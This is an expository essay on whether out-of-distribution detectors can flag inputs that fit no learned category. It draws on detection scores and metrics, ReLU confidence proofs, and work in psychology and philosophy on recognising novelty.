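# Can out-of-distribution detectors flag inputs that fit no learned category?

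## How an out-of-distribution detector works

Engineers add an out-of-distribution detector to a machine-learning model to flag inputs that come from a different source than the model's training data. Without one, an image classifier trained only to label photographs as "cat" or "dog" will give one of those labels to a photograph of an aeroplane, because it has no output for "neither". Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) add in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the classifier may assign the wrong label with high confidence if the aeroplane happens to have the features that separate cats from dogs.

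The name comes from statistics, where a distribution is the source that generates the data. Inputs from the same source as the training data are in-distribution (ID), and those from a different source are out-of-distribution (OOD).

Adding classes does not solve the problem. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, has 1,000 classes, but none for rangoli, a South Asian decorative art form. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) reports that ImageNet classifiers assigned rangoli images to many unrelated labels. Mahdavi and Carvalho (2021), in *A Survey on Open Set Recognition*, attribute such errors to the closed-set assumption that every future input will belong to a known class. A classifier designed this way always returns the likeliest known class. Such errors are a nuisance in a photo app but could be much more serious in a self-driving car, which should hand control to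 a person when something unfamiliar is in the road.

### From photograph to probabilities

A photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers. Each layer transforms these numbers, and the last layer before the class scores produces a list of numbers called the features. Training adjusts the layers until the features of cats are easy to tell apart from those of dogs. It does not reward the network for recording information that doesn't help separate them.

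A final layer turns the features into one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function then converts logits into probabilities. With two classes the formula is

p(dog) = exp(z_dog) / (exp(z_dog) + exp(z_cat)),

where z stands for a logit. If the dog logit is 4 and the cat logit is 1, the probability of dog comes out at about 95%. But it also comes out at 95% if the logits are −6 and −9, because only the gap between them matters. An aeroplane that scores badly on both classes can therefore still leave the network as a 95% dog. The probabilities must add up to 100%, and no share of the total is set aside for anything else.

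A classifier can be very confident about an input that fits none of its categories. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and it gave its predicted digit an average probability of 91%. Their paper, *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, set up the detection task in roughly its present form. Mahdavi and Carvalho show geometrically how such confidence can arise, using a simpler kind of classifier that separates bicycles from aeroplanes with a flat boundary. Its confidence grows with distance from the boundary, so it labels an unknown object far out on the aeroplane side "aeroplane" with very high confidence.

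### The score and the threshold

A detector adds a score and a threshold λ to this pipeline. The score, S(x), is a single number meant to express how strange the input x is. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) flag x as OOD if S(x) ≥ λ and otherwise accept it as familiar. Some papers reverse the sign so that a high score means familiar, which makes no practical difference. Many detectors are "post-hoc", which Lee and Kang (2026) describe in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* as computing the score from the activations of an already trained classifier.

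The simplest score is one minus the highest softmax probability. Suppose the threshold λ is 0.3. The aeroplane that the classifier labelled 95% dog has a score of 0.05, so the detector accepts it. A terrier half hidden under a blanket might be labelled 55% dog and 45% cat, giving a score of 0.45, so the detector flags it. Both decisions are wrong because the score measures uncertainty between the known classes, which doesn't always show whether the input belongs to any of them. Other scores measure how far the input's features lie from those of the training data, or how probable the input is under a model of that data.

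Engineers usually set λ without using any unfamiliar inputs. They hold back some cat and dog photographs from training, compute the score of each, and set λ so that 95% of the scores fall below it. The detector will then wrongly flag about 5% of cat and dog photographs, provided future ones resemble those held back. Engineers still don't know how many aeroplanes it will catch.

### Which differences count

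Researchers distinguish two ways an input can differ from the training data. In covariate shift, the input belongs to a known class but looks different, such as a noisy photo or a cartoon of a dog when the classifier was trained on clear photos of dogs. In semantic shift, the input belongs to a class absent from training, such as an aeroplane when the classifier was trained only on animals. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) describe these shifts using the distribution of inputs, P(X), and the distribution of labels, P(Y). Covariate shift changes only P(X), while semantic shift changes both, since pictures of new classes also look different.

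Which inputs an OOD detector should flag depends partly on what the model is for. Most work on OOD detection tries to detect only semantic shift, where an input belongs to none of the learned categories. Zhang and colleagues count a blurry dog as in-distribution because a good classifier should still call it a dog. But a hospital may prefer a model that refuses any scan unlike those it trained on, even if the diagnosis is one it covers, and Yang and colleagues accept that detecting this kind of covariate shift makes sense in high-risk settings.

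The literature also sorts OOD inputs into near and far, often without measuring distance. In *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, near-OOD datasets differ from the training data only in their classes, while far-OOD datasets also look obviously different. When the training data is CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the later version sorts by content, counting other everyday objects as near and digits, textures and scenery as far. That judgement was too unclear with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so Zhang and colleagues sorted the OOD datasets by how well existing detectors did on them. On ImageNet, "far" therefore means easy for existing detectors, so better results on far datasets are to be expected.

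Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is easy to confuse with two related tasks, anomaly detection and open-set recognition. Anomaly detection treats all normal data as one class and looks for whatever deviates from it, such as a scratched part on an assembly line. Li and colleagues stress that an anomaly doesn't have to come from a different source. A hairless cat may be an outlier among the training photographs and still be in-distribution, because the same source produced it. Open-set recognition is nearly the same task as OOD detection, since both ask a classifier to sort the known classes and reject the rest. The main difference Yang and colleagues find is in how researchers build the tests. Open-set researchers tend to split one dataset, for example by training on six of the ten handwritten digits and holding out the other four as unknowns. OOD researchers usually treat one whole dataset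 as familiar and take unfamiliar images from other datasets, which may differ in style as well as subject.

### What the two standard numbers measure

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a detector ranks a random out-of-distribution input as stranger than a random in-distribution input, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Calculating AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold.

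FPR@95 is the share of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs that a detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution (ID) inputs. Lower is better. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) uses this definition, in which a false positive is an OOD input accepted as ID. Other papers set the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs, then report the share of ID inputs it wrongly flags. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) describes both conventions. Anyone comparing results across papers has to check which one each paper uses.

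Suppose 10,000 photographs pass through a detector, of which 100 are novel. The threshold accepts 95% of familiar inputs, and FPR@95 is 60%. This rate is realistic, since Li and colleagues found an average FPR@95 above 60% for logit-based scores across 14 classifiers trained on ImageNet.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Familiar | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
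| Total | 535 | 9,465 | 10,000 |

The detector flags 40 of the 100 novel photographs and raises 495 false alarms, so about 7% of its 535 alarms are correct. Someone who has to check every alarm will go through about thirteen for each novel photograph, and may well stop checking.

If half of the 10,000 photographs are novel, the same detector catches 2,000 of them and raises 250 false alarms, so 89% of its alarms are correct. AUROC and FPR@95 are the same in both cases because neither depends on how common novel inputs are. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that AUROC is not ideal when one group is much larger than the other. The true proportion can't be estimated from the training data, which by definition contains no OOD inputs. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists this among the core difficulties of OOD detection.

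A detector can also have a respectable AUROC but catch almost nothing at its actual threshold. Liang and colleagues tested a classifier of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, on images of random noise, scoring each input by its highest softmax probability. AUROC was 0.84, but the threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar photographs also accepted 99.2% of the noise. Both figures are possible because the noise usually scored lower than most of the photographs but rarely low enough to fall among the lowest-scoring 5%, which the threshold rejected.

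### Three meanings of "fits no learned category"

A model's features may encode what distinguishes a new class from the training classes. If a classifier trained on cats and dogs receives an image of an aeroplane, every feature that responds to fur or ears might have a low value, a combination far from that of any cat or dog in training. Some score could detect this difference, though any particular score may still miss it.

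A detector that uses only the network's features or logits cannot detect an unrepresented difference, which is a difference between an input and the training data that does not affect the features. Suppose a photograph of a fox produces exactly the same features as a photograph of a dog. The final layer computes the logits from the features alone, so the two photographs also have the same logits and the same score. No threshold will flag the fox and accept the dog. A detector could only distinguish them by using an earlier layer or the pixels. Exact matches are presumably rare, but heavily overlapping features cause much the same problem.

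Some inputs fit no human category either, and the standard definitions leave little room for them. Zhang and colleagues assume each image has a true label, and call the image OOD if that label is missing from the training list. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) also defines the task by labels outside the training set, and notes that the rule that assigns labels may represent human labellers. Rangoli easily meets such a definition because many people know what it is, but an object nobody has classified does not, at least until someone names it. Random noise is perhaps the closest to a nameless input in the usual test sets, though it has a name too. Whether people have a word for an object also doesn't directly affect its features, so a nameless object could produce unusual features or ordinary ones.

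### Flagging an input and saying what is new about it

A detector gives each input a score, which a threshold turns into a yes or a no. In their formal treatment, Fang and colleagues put every out-of-distribution input into a single extra class, K+1, where K is the number of classes the model knows. They do not require the detector to work out which new class an input belongs to, so an aeroplane and a teapot get the same flag if neither belongs to a known class.

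Identifying what is new about the aeroplane is a further task, with its own research fields. Yang and colleagues describe novelty discovery, which looks for new classes in unlabelled data, and open-world recognition, in which a system flags new images, labels them as new classes and goes on learning from them. These tasks require a way of grouping inputs, which flagging does not obviously need. For example, someone who already knows that the rangoli images are all rangoli can compare their labels and see that they are unrelated, but a detector that scores one image at a time cannot make that comparison.

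The question is whether a detector can flag an input that fits none of its model's learned categories. The strong claim is that recognising novelty requires prior categories, while the weak claim is that it requires only some prior standard of comparison, such as features, a distance or an expectation.

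## The trick playing cards and the claim that novelty needs prior categories

Much of the case for the strong claim relies on a psychology experiment with playing cards. In *On the Perception of Incongruity*, Bruner and Postman (1949) showed 28 Harvard and Radcliffe students five cards each, one at a time, for a fraction of a second. Some cards were ordinary, and others had the wrong colour for their suit, such as a red six of spades or a black four of hearts.

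The cards appeared in a tachistoscope, a device that displays an image for a controlled time. Each card was shown three times for 10 milliseconds, then three times for 30, then for 50, and so on up to one second. After every exposure the student described everything they saw or thought they saw, and the experimenters moved on once the student had named the card correctly twice in a row. Bruner and Postman couldn't get a playing-card company to print the trick cards, so they made them with poster paint. The red paint came out slightly muddy, so they used it on the ordinary red cards too, so that the shade would affect both kinds.

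On average, the students recognised ordinary cards at 28 milliseconds and trick cards at 114. They recognised every ordinary card by 350 milliseconds, but still failed to recognise about 10% of the trick cards at a full second.

### What the students saw instead

All but one of the 28 students at some point took a trick card for an ordinary one. A student looking at a red six of spades might confidently report the six of spades or the six of hearts, depending on whether they went by shape or colour. One student called the black three of hearts the three of spades 44 times in a row. Half of the students saw some of the red trick cards in a colour between red and the expected black, such as purple or "lighter than black, blacker than red". Only 15% did this with the ordinary red cards, which had the same paint.

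Some students reported that something was wrong with a card before they could say what. Six of them complained about the position of the symbols. The symbols were placed correctly for hearts, which point down in the top half of a card, but spades point up there, so a student who took black hearts for spades thought they were upside down. Four of the six eventually recognised the card. The unease could also turn into confusion, which 16 students showed at some stage. The most confused of them said, "I'm not even sure now what a spade looks like!"

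This unease is the closest thing in the experiment to a detector's flag, because people felt it without identifying what was new. But it also depended on a category, since the symbols looked upside down only to someone who had already decided that they were spades.

Students recognised trick cards faster after they had already seen one. Those who saw a trick card first needed 360 milliseconds on average to recognise it. Seeing ordinary cards first didn't help (420 milliseconds, not a significant difference), but seeing one trick card first cut the time to 230 milliseconds, and seeing two or three cut it to 84. Bruner and Postman concluded that the students had learned to expect wrong colours, though they admitted that their design could not fully separate this from the effect of general practice.

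These figures seem inconsistent with the overall average of 114 milliseconds. Every student's first trick card belongs to the 360 or the 420 group, and nobody saw more than four trick cards, so an ordinary mean of the same data could not be below about 190. Bruner and Postman may have treated the cards that students never recognised differently in the two calculations. Trick cards took longer either way, but the often-repeated figure of "four times as long" is less reliable than it appears.

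The explanation is also in dispute. FORRT's *On the Perception of Incongruity*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one 2011 re-examination of the experiment by Horner and Tung and records its outcome as mixed. It quotes their conclusion that the findings are "inconsistent with an interpretation of resistance to incongruities". If that is right, people may be slow to recognise trick cards for some reason other than resisting what they don't expect.

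Someone who had never seen a pack of cards would presumably find nothing odd about a red spade. This is the best reason to think the experiment supports the strong claim, although Bruner and Postman did not test any such person. The trick cards are a special kind of novelty, since each combines a familiar colour with a familiar suit in a way that the known categories rule out, unlike an aeroplane shown to a classifier of cats and dogs. The knowledge that makes a red spade odd also led nearly every student to miss it at first.

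### Kuhn on anomalies in science

The experiment is famous among philosophers largely because the historian of science Kuhn (1962) used it in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* as a model of scientific discovery. Kuhn argued that scientists normally work within a paradigm, a shared body of theory, methods and standard examples. At first they see only what the paradigm leads them to expect. Then they notice that something is wrong and adjust their categories until the anomaly is what they expect. Kuhn wrote that "anomaly appears only against the background provided by the paradigm".

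The discovery of X-rays is one of his cases. In 1895 Wilhelm Röntgen noticed a screen glowing when it should not have been, and he investigated. At least one other researcher had seen the same glow but had not discovered X-rays. No theory of the time ruled out X-rays, but physicists across Europe were using similar equipment and assumed they knew what it emitted. The physicist Lord Kelvin at first called X-rays a hoax.

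The case of oxygen is even closer to the problem of detection. Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier used a standard test for the quality of air. They mixed two volumes of a gas with one volume of nitric oxide, shook the mixture over water, and measured how much gas remained. Ordinary air left one volume, and chemists expected from experience that any other gas would leave more. Oxygen also left about one volume, so both men took it for air. Much later, and partly by accident, Priestley tried four times as much nitric oxide, and almost nothing remained.

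The standard test did not represent the difference between oxygen and air, since both gases gave the same reading. A chemist who already had the concept of oxygen, but only this test to go by, would still have been unable to tell them apart. Priestley needed a different measurement. When he made it, he was surprised because the result was far from the number he expected, and an expected number is a standard of comparison but hardly a scheme of categories. Kuhn's own example therefore supports the weak claim better than the strong one, even though he describes discovery as a change of "conceptual categories".

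Kuhn also claimed that a more precise and far-reaching paradigm makes anomalies easier to notice. An astronomer who can predict a planet's position very precisely will notice a deviation that a casual observer would miss. This suggests that a more detailed model of the familiar data should improve a detector's performance. The playing cards partly suggest the opposite, because strong expectations can also make people see what they expect. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is larger in a given detector.

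### Kant on concepts and Davidson on alien languages

Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) contains an older argument that perception needs concepts. Kant held that knowledge combines intuitions, through which the senses present particular objects, with concepts, through which people think of those objects as belonging to kinds. He wrote, "Thoughts without content are empty, intuitions without concepts are blind." A defender of the strong claim can build on this by arguing that recognising something as new means judging that it is new, and that judging takes concepts. A mind without concepts might then receive an unfamiliar sight but could not recognise it as unfamiliar. Kant did not draw this conclusion about novelty.

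Kant's categories are twelve very general concepts, such as substance and cause, which he thought people need in order to experience objects at all. Nobody learns them from examples. The classes of an image classifier are more like what he called empirical concepts, such as the concept of a dog. A person could need all twelve of Kant's categories to notice an unfamiliar animal without needing the concept of any particular kind of animal. So even if Kant was right, his argument doesn't show that recognising novelty requires learned categories.

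Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued against conceptual relativism, the view that people may have systems of concepts, or conceptual schemes, so unlike ours that nothing they think has a counterpart in our language. He tied schemes to languages, so that two people have different schemes only if nobody can translate one's language into the other's. The relativist must then explain what would make something a language if we could not translate any of it. The usual answers are that it organises the world (or experience), or that it fits the world (or experience).

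Davidson rejected both organising and fitting as accounts of what a conceptual scheme does. Organising requires several separate things to organise. A person can tidy a closet by arranging the shoes and shirts in it, but would be baffled if told to organise the closet itself and not its contents. A language that arranged things we can already tell apart would have much in common with ours, and we could begin to translate it. Fitting also fails, because a theory that fits all possible evidence is simply true, so an alien scheme would be one that is largely true but that we can't translate.

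That description makes sense only if we understand truth in a language apart from translation, and Davidson argued that we don't. He relied on the logician Alfred Tarski's test for any theory of truth. The theory must yield, for each sentence of the language, a statement like "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white", where "snow is white" translates the German.

Davidson then turned to languages that we can translate only in part. If a friend with good eyesight calls a passing ketch a yawl (both are two-masted sailing boats), she most likely uses the word differently. We can conclude this only because we assume that she sees the same boat and shares most of our beliefs about it. Without any shared beliefs, we could not count anything she said as a mistake or as a different use of a word. He concluded that we could never be in a position to judge that someone's concepts were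 radically different from our own.

Davidson wrote about speakers and never about single perceptions or images, so applying his argument to a detector is an inference. By analogy, an input might count as different only if it shares some features with the training data. An aeroplane can differ from a cat in outline and texture because photographs of both have outlines and textures. If an input had nothing in common with the training data, there would be nothing to compare.

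The analogy is limited because Davidson's argument is about interpreting people, which means working out what they believe, and a photograph has no beliefs. The argument is also about describing what an alien scheme contains. A traveller who overhears a language she doesn't speak can recognise that it is unfamiliar without translating a word. So the argument may apply to identifying what is new about an input but not to flagging it.

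There is another problem with using Davidson to support the strong claim. The claim is easiest to picture as a set of categories that sort raw experience, and Davidson rejected this division between scheme and content, calling it a dogma of empiricism. The rest of his argument requires a shared background, and a background of shared features would satisfy the weak claim.

### Noticing without a concept

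Kant himself described how people deal with a thing for which they have no concept. In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), he distinguished determining judgement, in which a person applies a concept they already have, from reflecting judgement, in which they have only the particular thing and must look for a concept to fit it. A botanist, for example, can notice that a plant is strange before she has any concept of its kind. She might then compare its leaves and flowers with those of plants she knows and end up describing a new species.

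This shows that a person doesn't need a category for the new thing. That is consistent with the strong claim, which is only that a person needs some prior scheme of categories. The botanist has many categories, including all the known species that the plant doesn't match. To refute the strong claim, its opponents need a case in which categories play no part.

Philosophers who defend nonconceptual content think perception supplies such cases. Gareth Evans argued in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) that people can see far more shades of colour than they have concepts for. Someone comparing two paint samples may see that one red is slightly darker without having a concept for either shade. John McDowell replied in *Mind and World* (1994) that she can form a concept on the spot by thinking of "that shade" while she looks at it.

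Evans's defenders answer that having a concept should involve being able to recognise its instances again. The person with the paint samples may be unable to pick out the same red an hour later. If she can't, she was using "that shade" to point at the colour, and it was not much of a concept. The disagreement is largely about how much a concept requires, but at least on a demanding view, people can see differences they have no concepts for.

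Recognising that a sample is new involves comparing it with the past, whereas seeing that two samples differ requires no memory when both are in view. The clearest evidence that the brain can compare the present with the past automatically comes from recordings of its electrical activity.

### The brain's response to an odd tone

Mismatch negativity is an electrical response of the brain to a sound that breaks a pattern. Risto Näätänen and colleagues described it in 1978. In a typical experiment, a listener reads a book or watches a silent film while the same tone repeats, and occasionally a slightly higher tone replaces it. Researchers subtract the average response to the repeated tone from the average response to the odd one. The difference is a negative voltage at the scalp, usually between 100 and 250 milliseconds after the odd tone begins. It appears even though the listener isn't paying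 attention to the tones, and researchers have also recorded a version of it in sleeping newborns.

A simpler possible explanation requires no comparison. Neurons that respond to the repeated tone may tire, while those that respond to the odd tone stay fresh and react more strongly. To test this, researchers play the odd tone among many different tones, so that it is just as rare but there is no repeated tone for it to differ from. The response is usually smaller, which suggests that tiredness does not fully explain it. In other experiments, listeners hear pairs of tones that rise in pitch from varying starting pitches, and an occasional pair that falls produces the response. Researchers still disagree about how much of the effect comes from tired neurons.

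Mismatch negativity is probably the best human evidence against the strong claim. The listener's brain compares each sound with a trace of the sounds just before it, which it built up in seconds without learning the name or kind of anything. Insects seem to do something similar. In the fruit fly's smell circuit, a single output neuron responds strongly to a new odour and more weakly as it becomes familiar.

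Learned categories can still strengthen the mismatch response to an odd sound. In 1997 Näätänen and colleagues played vowels to Finnish and Estonian speakers, including one that exists in Estonian but not in Finnish. That vowel produced a larger mismatch response in the Estonians than in the Finns. But the response can occur without learned categories, since pure tones produce it too.

A defender of the strong claim could also reply that a listener who is reading a book may never notice the odd tone, so the brain has responded but the person hasn't recognised anything. If recognition means a conscious judgement, mismatch negativity doesn't count against the strong claim. But an out-of-distribution detector doesn't make conscious judgements either, and it only has to respond more strongly to unfamiliar inputs.

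### Kittens raised among stripes

In 1970, Colin Blakemore and Grahame Cooper published an experiment on kittens raised without seeing a basic visual feature. They kept the kittens in the dark from birth, except for several hours a day in a tall cylinder with striped walls. Some saw only vertical stripes and others only horizontal ones. A wide collar stopped each kitten from seeing its own body.

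When the kittens were five months old, Blakemore and Cooper began letting them explore a furnished room. The animals were clumsy and seemed blind to lines in the orientation they had not grown up with. When an experimenter shook an upright rod, a kitten raised with vertical stripes came to play with it, while one raised with horizontal stripes ignored it. When the experimenter turned the rod on its side, the second kitten came to play and the first ignored it. Recordings from the visual cortex of two of the animals showed no neurons that responded best to lines close to the missing orientation.

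If this is right, a horizontal rod was completely new to a kitten raised with vertical stripes, yet the kitten did not react to it. The kitten had a category for rods, since it played with the same rod held upright, but it lacked neurons that responded to the horizontal orientation. The experiment is a plausible biological example of an unrepresented difference, and it suggests that animals don't notice novelty that affects none of the features their brains compute.

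Later studies only partly supported this result. Michael Stryker and Helen Sherk reported in 1975 that they could not reproduce the effect on the cortex when they sampled neurons more systematically, though Stryker and others found a bias in kittens that wore goggles with stripes inside. In 1999 Frank Sengpiel and colleagues mapped the cortex of kittens raised among stripes and found that the familiar orientation took up more of its surface, up to twice as much, but that some areas still responded to orientations the animals had never seen. Early experience seems to have weakened the kittens' response to the missing orientation without abolishing it, so the comparison with completely identical features goes too far.

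### When people judge that a category is new

Navarro and Kemp (2017), in *None of the above*, studied how people judge whether an object belongs to a category they have never met. In their first experiment, 200 online participants read lists of insects caught in traps, with each species identified only by a code such as GX12. They then estimated the chance that the next insect would belong to a new species. Adding an insect of a species already on the list lowered the estimate by about 9 percentage points on average, while adding one of a new species raised it by about 7.5.

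Both effects seem obvious, but many models of learning don't produce them. The simplest model gives each category a probability equal to its share of the objects seen so far. Those shares add up to 100%, so a new category gets a probability of zero, which is the closed-set assumption again. Navarro and Kemp considered models that hold something back:

P(new) = (θ + Kα) / (θ + N).

Here N is the number of objects seen so far and K is the number of categories they belong to. The number θ (theta) sets how strongly the learner initially expects new categories, and α (alpha) sets how much each new category raises the expectation of more.

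Suppose θ is 1 and α is 0.5. After four insects of two species, the chance that the next one is a new species is (1 + 1) / (1 + 4), or 40%. If the four insects are of four species, the chance is (1 + 2) / (1 + 4), or 60%. An influential earlier model by the psychologist John Anderson in effect sets α to zero, which gives 20% in both cases because only the number of insects matters. The participants clearly distinguished between such cases. The versions that best matched their answers across the experiments estimated θ and α from the objects seen so far instead of fixing them in advance.

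The first two experiments tested whether people expected something new before they saw the next insect. In the third, 399 people learned nonsense names for objects that varied along a single dimension, such as size, and then named one more object or answered "new". They answered "new" 47% of the time when the last object was fairly close to the nearest known example, and 71% of the time when it was twice as far away.

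Apart from the effect of distance, extra examples of a distant category made people less likely to answer "new", although almost nobody thought the last object belonged to that category. The same pattern appeared in a fourth experiment, where the pictures of all but one of the earlier objects were hidden, so the extra examples could not have changed how similar the last object looked.

Navarro and Kemp combine the two influences with Bayes' rule. Their model multiplies the prior probability of each category by how well the object's features fit it. It includes "new" as one more option, a catch-all hypothesis that covers every category not yet on the list. Since nobody knows what a new category will look like, the model treats all feature values as almost equally likely under "new". An object close to a known example therefore fits that example's category much better than "new", while a distant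 object fits no known category well.

These results show that people use their knowledge of categories when they judge whether a category is new. They are weaker evidence that noticing novelty in general requires categories, because the participants had to answer in terms of categories. They might have relied on distance alone if asked whether they had seen anything like the object before.

The same problem affects how Navarro and Kemp describe work with animals. An animal that hears or sees the same thing repeatedly reacts less and less, then reacts strongly again when something very different appears. Navarro and Kemp suggest that this renewed reaction can be interpreted as detecting a novel category. But the same reaction would occur if the animal only compared each stimulus with a memory of recent ones.

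### What would count as evidence about a detector

The strong claim, that a detector needs categories, implies the weak claim, that it needs something to compare inputs with, because a scheme of categories is a standard of comparison. But showing that a detector needs something to compare inputs with does not show that it needs categories.

Either claim can be tested on a detector only if "recognising" means flagging novel inputs more reliably than chance. Some philosophers would object that a detector only produces a number and so never recognises anything. If they are right, no result about detectors could count for or against the strong claim.

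Even with this definition, the strong claim is false for some kinds of novelty. A light meter has no categories, but it could flag night-time photographs in a collection taken at noon. The claim is more interesting for semantic shift, where the input may have the same lighting, style and background as the training data.

The best evidence against the strong claim would be a detector that flags new classes well without using any division of the training data into kinds. Removing the class labels is not enough, because a network trained without labels may still produce features in which cats and dogs form separate groups. Researchers would also have to check whether the detector relies on those groups. They could train it on a single class, or use a score that ignores the groups instead of one that compares an input with each group.

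Researchers would have evidence for the strong claim if they kept the features fixed, removed all information about categories from the score, and found that the detector could no longer tell new classes from old ones. A smaller drop in AUROC would show only that categories help. It also doesn't matter that researchers use categories to decide which test images count as novel, because a detector can give aeroplanes high scores without using the list of classes that omits them.

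If the weak claim is right, a detector that relies on certain features should miss inputs that differ from the training data only in other ways, as Priestley's test missed oxygen. Giving it different features should change which inputs it misses. According to the familiarity hypothesis, a more specific version of this idea, detectors respond to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones.

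The weak claim may be true almost by definition, because an input is only novel relative to something. To refute it, a detector would have to flag novel inputs without comparing them with anything. An engineer could write a rule that flags any image resembling random noise without using training data, but the rule would still rely on the engineer's expectation that photographs don't look like noise. Experiments can still show which standard a detector uses and which differences that standard leaves out.

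## Confidence scores tested on striped textures and photographs of several objects

The simplest detectors use only a classifier's logits. Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline, the highest softmax probability, depends entirely on how well the input matches each category relative to the others, so it is a natural starting point for testing whether categories are what a detector needs.

Hendrycks and Gimpel found that the baseline worked better than might be expected from the probabilities alone. When they showed photographs of scenes to a CIFAR-10 classifier, it gave its predicted class an average probability of 72%, which is far too high for images that fit none of its ten classes. AUROC was still 0.95, because most CIFAR-10 photographs received even higher probabilities and a detector only has to rank the two groups correctly. The baseline did worse when the new inputs resembled the training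 data. For a classifier trained on 15 subjects of online discussion, AUROC was 0.75 on posts about five other subjects.

### Four scores from the same logits

Later researchers proposed other ways to turn the logits into a single number. With more than two classes, the softmax probability of class k is p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j), where the sum is over all classes. The table compares four scores for two inputs to a three-class classifier.

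| Score | Formula | Logits (3, 0, 0) | Logits (13, 10, 10) | Suggests novelty when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | max p_k | 0.91 | 0.91 | low |
| Entropy | −Σ p_k log p_k | 0.37 | 0.37 | high |
| Maximum logit | max z_k | 3 | 13 | low |
| Energy | −T log Σ exp(z_k / T) | −3.1 | −13.1 | high |

Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes. T is a constant called the temperature, set to 1 here.

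Both inputs have the same probabilities because softmax depends only on the gaps between logits. Their entropy is also the same, since it depends only on the probabilities. Their maximum logit and energy differ because these depend on how large the logits are. If large logits mean that an input strongly matches some class, the input with logits (3, 0, 0) is more likely to fit no learned category.

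Liu, Owens and colleagues introduced the energy score in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) and showed how it relates to the baseline, the maximum softmax probability. When T is 1, the logarithm of that probability equals the energy plus the maximum logit. For the two inputs above, −3.1 + 3 and −13.1 + 13 both give about −0.1, so the baseline can't separate them even though their energies differ by 10. In a real example, a CIFAR-10 classifier gave a top probability of 1.00 to a CIFAR-10 photograph and 0.99 to a photograph of a house number, while their energies were −11.2 and −7.1.

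Training doesn't directly reward low energy, which weakens Liu and colleagues' further argument that training lowers the energy of familiar data, so that energy reflects how probable an input is. The usual training penalty for a photograph of class y is −z_y + log Σ exp(z_j). Adding 10 to every logit leaves this penalty unchanged but lowers the energy by 10. Familiar photographs still often have larger logits, probably because they contain more of the features that the network learned to respond to.

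Some classes also have larger logits than others on familiar data, even when the evidence for them is no stronger (*TriScore*, 2026). If dogs usually get a logit of 8 and cats a logit of 5, an 8 is ordinary for a dog but high for a cat. *TriScore* therefore subtracts each class's average logit before computing the energy.

Experiments with energy have given mixed results. Across six sets of unfamiliar images, Liu and colleagues found that replacing the maximum softmax probability with energy cut a CIFAR-10 classifier's average FPR@95 from 51% to 33%. But average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and on images of textures it fell from 0.885 to 0.852. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) compared energy with softmax entropy over 25 runs of a similar classifier and found almost no difference in AUROC. On house numbers, energy scored 0.946 and softmax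 entropy 0.944. On CIFAR-100, energy scored 0.889 and softmax entropy 0.894. Energy may therefore help at a particular threshold without improving the overall ranking much.

### Why confidence can grow with distance

Mahdavi and Carvalho's classifier of bicycles and aeroplanes became more confident the farther an input was from its flat boundary. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a common type of neural network behaves similarly.

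A ReLU (rectified linear unit) is on when its input is positive, and outputs that input. Otherwise it is off and outputs zero. As long as no unit switches, the whole network is a linear function plus a constant, so the logit of class k is v_k · x + a_k, where x is the list of pixel values, v_k is a list of weights and a_k is a constant. Different patterns of on and off units divide the space of possible inputs into regions, each with its own weights and constants.

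Multiplying all the pixel values of an image x by a growing number α moves the image along a straight line away from the origin, which is an entirely black image. The number of regions is finite because a network has finitely many units. Each region is convex, so a straight line can't leave it and come back. The line can therefore cross only finitely many borders, and eventually it stays in one region forever.

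In that last region, the gap between the logits of classes k and j is

α (v_k − v_j) · x + (a_k − a_j).

The gap between the leading class and any other class grows in proportion to α. With two classes and a gap of 0.5α, the top probability is 73% when α is 2, 99.3% when α is 10 and 99.995% when α is 20, and it approaches 100% as α increases further. The proof assumes that no two classes have identical weights in the region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very mild condition. The result may not hold for a negligible set of starting images where two classes tie.

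Dividing the logits by a fixed temperature before softmax only delays the effect, because the gap still grows without limit. The theorem does not determine how the maximum logit and the energy change. Both scores make the input look increasingly familiar if the leading class's logit rises along the line, but they eventually flag it if all the logits fall.

Hein and colleagues tested the prediction by brightening images of random noise until a classifier was 99.9% confident. The median brightening factor, α, was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits and 8.1 for one of CIFAR-10. Real images have limited pixel values, so the theorem does not directly apply to them. But when they clipped the brightened noise back to the allowed range, almost all of it still received more than 95% confidence. They also searched for small changes to noise images that would raise confidence while keeping pixel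 values within that range. On CIFAR-10, these changes raised average confidence to 100% and lowered AUROC to 0.035, so the detector nearly always ranked the noise as more familiar than the photographs.

Some classifiers don't have this problem. Hein and colleagues proved that a radial basis function network, which computes its logits from the input's distances to the training examples, gives all classes nearly equal probability far from those examples. Each training example contributes exp(−γd²) times a weight, where d is its distance from the input and γ is a positive constant. These contributions shrink towards zero as the distances grow, so the logits become nearly equal. Both kinds of network learn the same categories, but only the radial basis function network has a built-in measure of distance. This fits the weak claim that a detector needs some standard of comparison, and it shows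 that learning categories isn't enough by itself.

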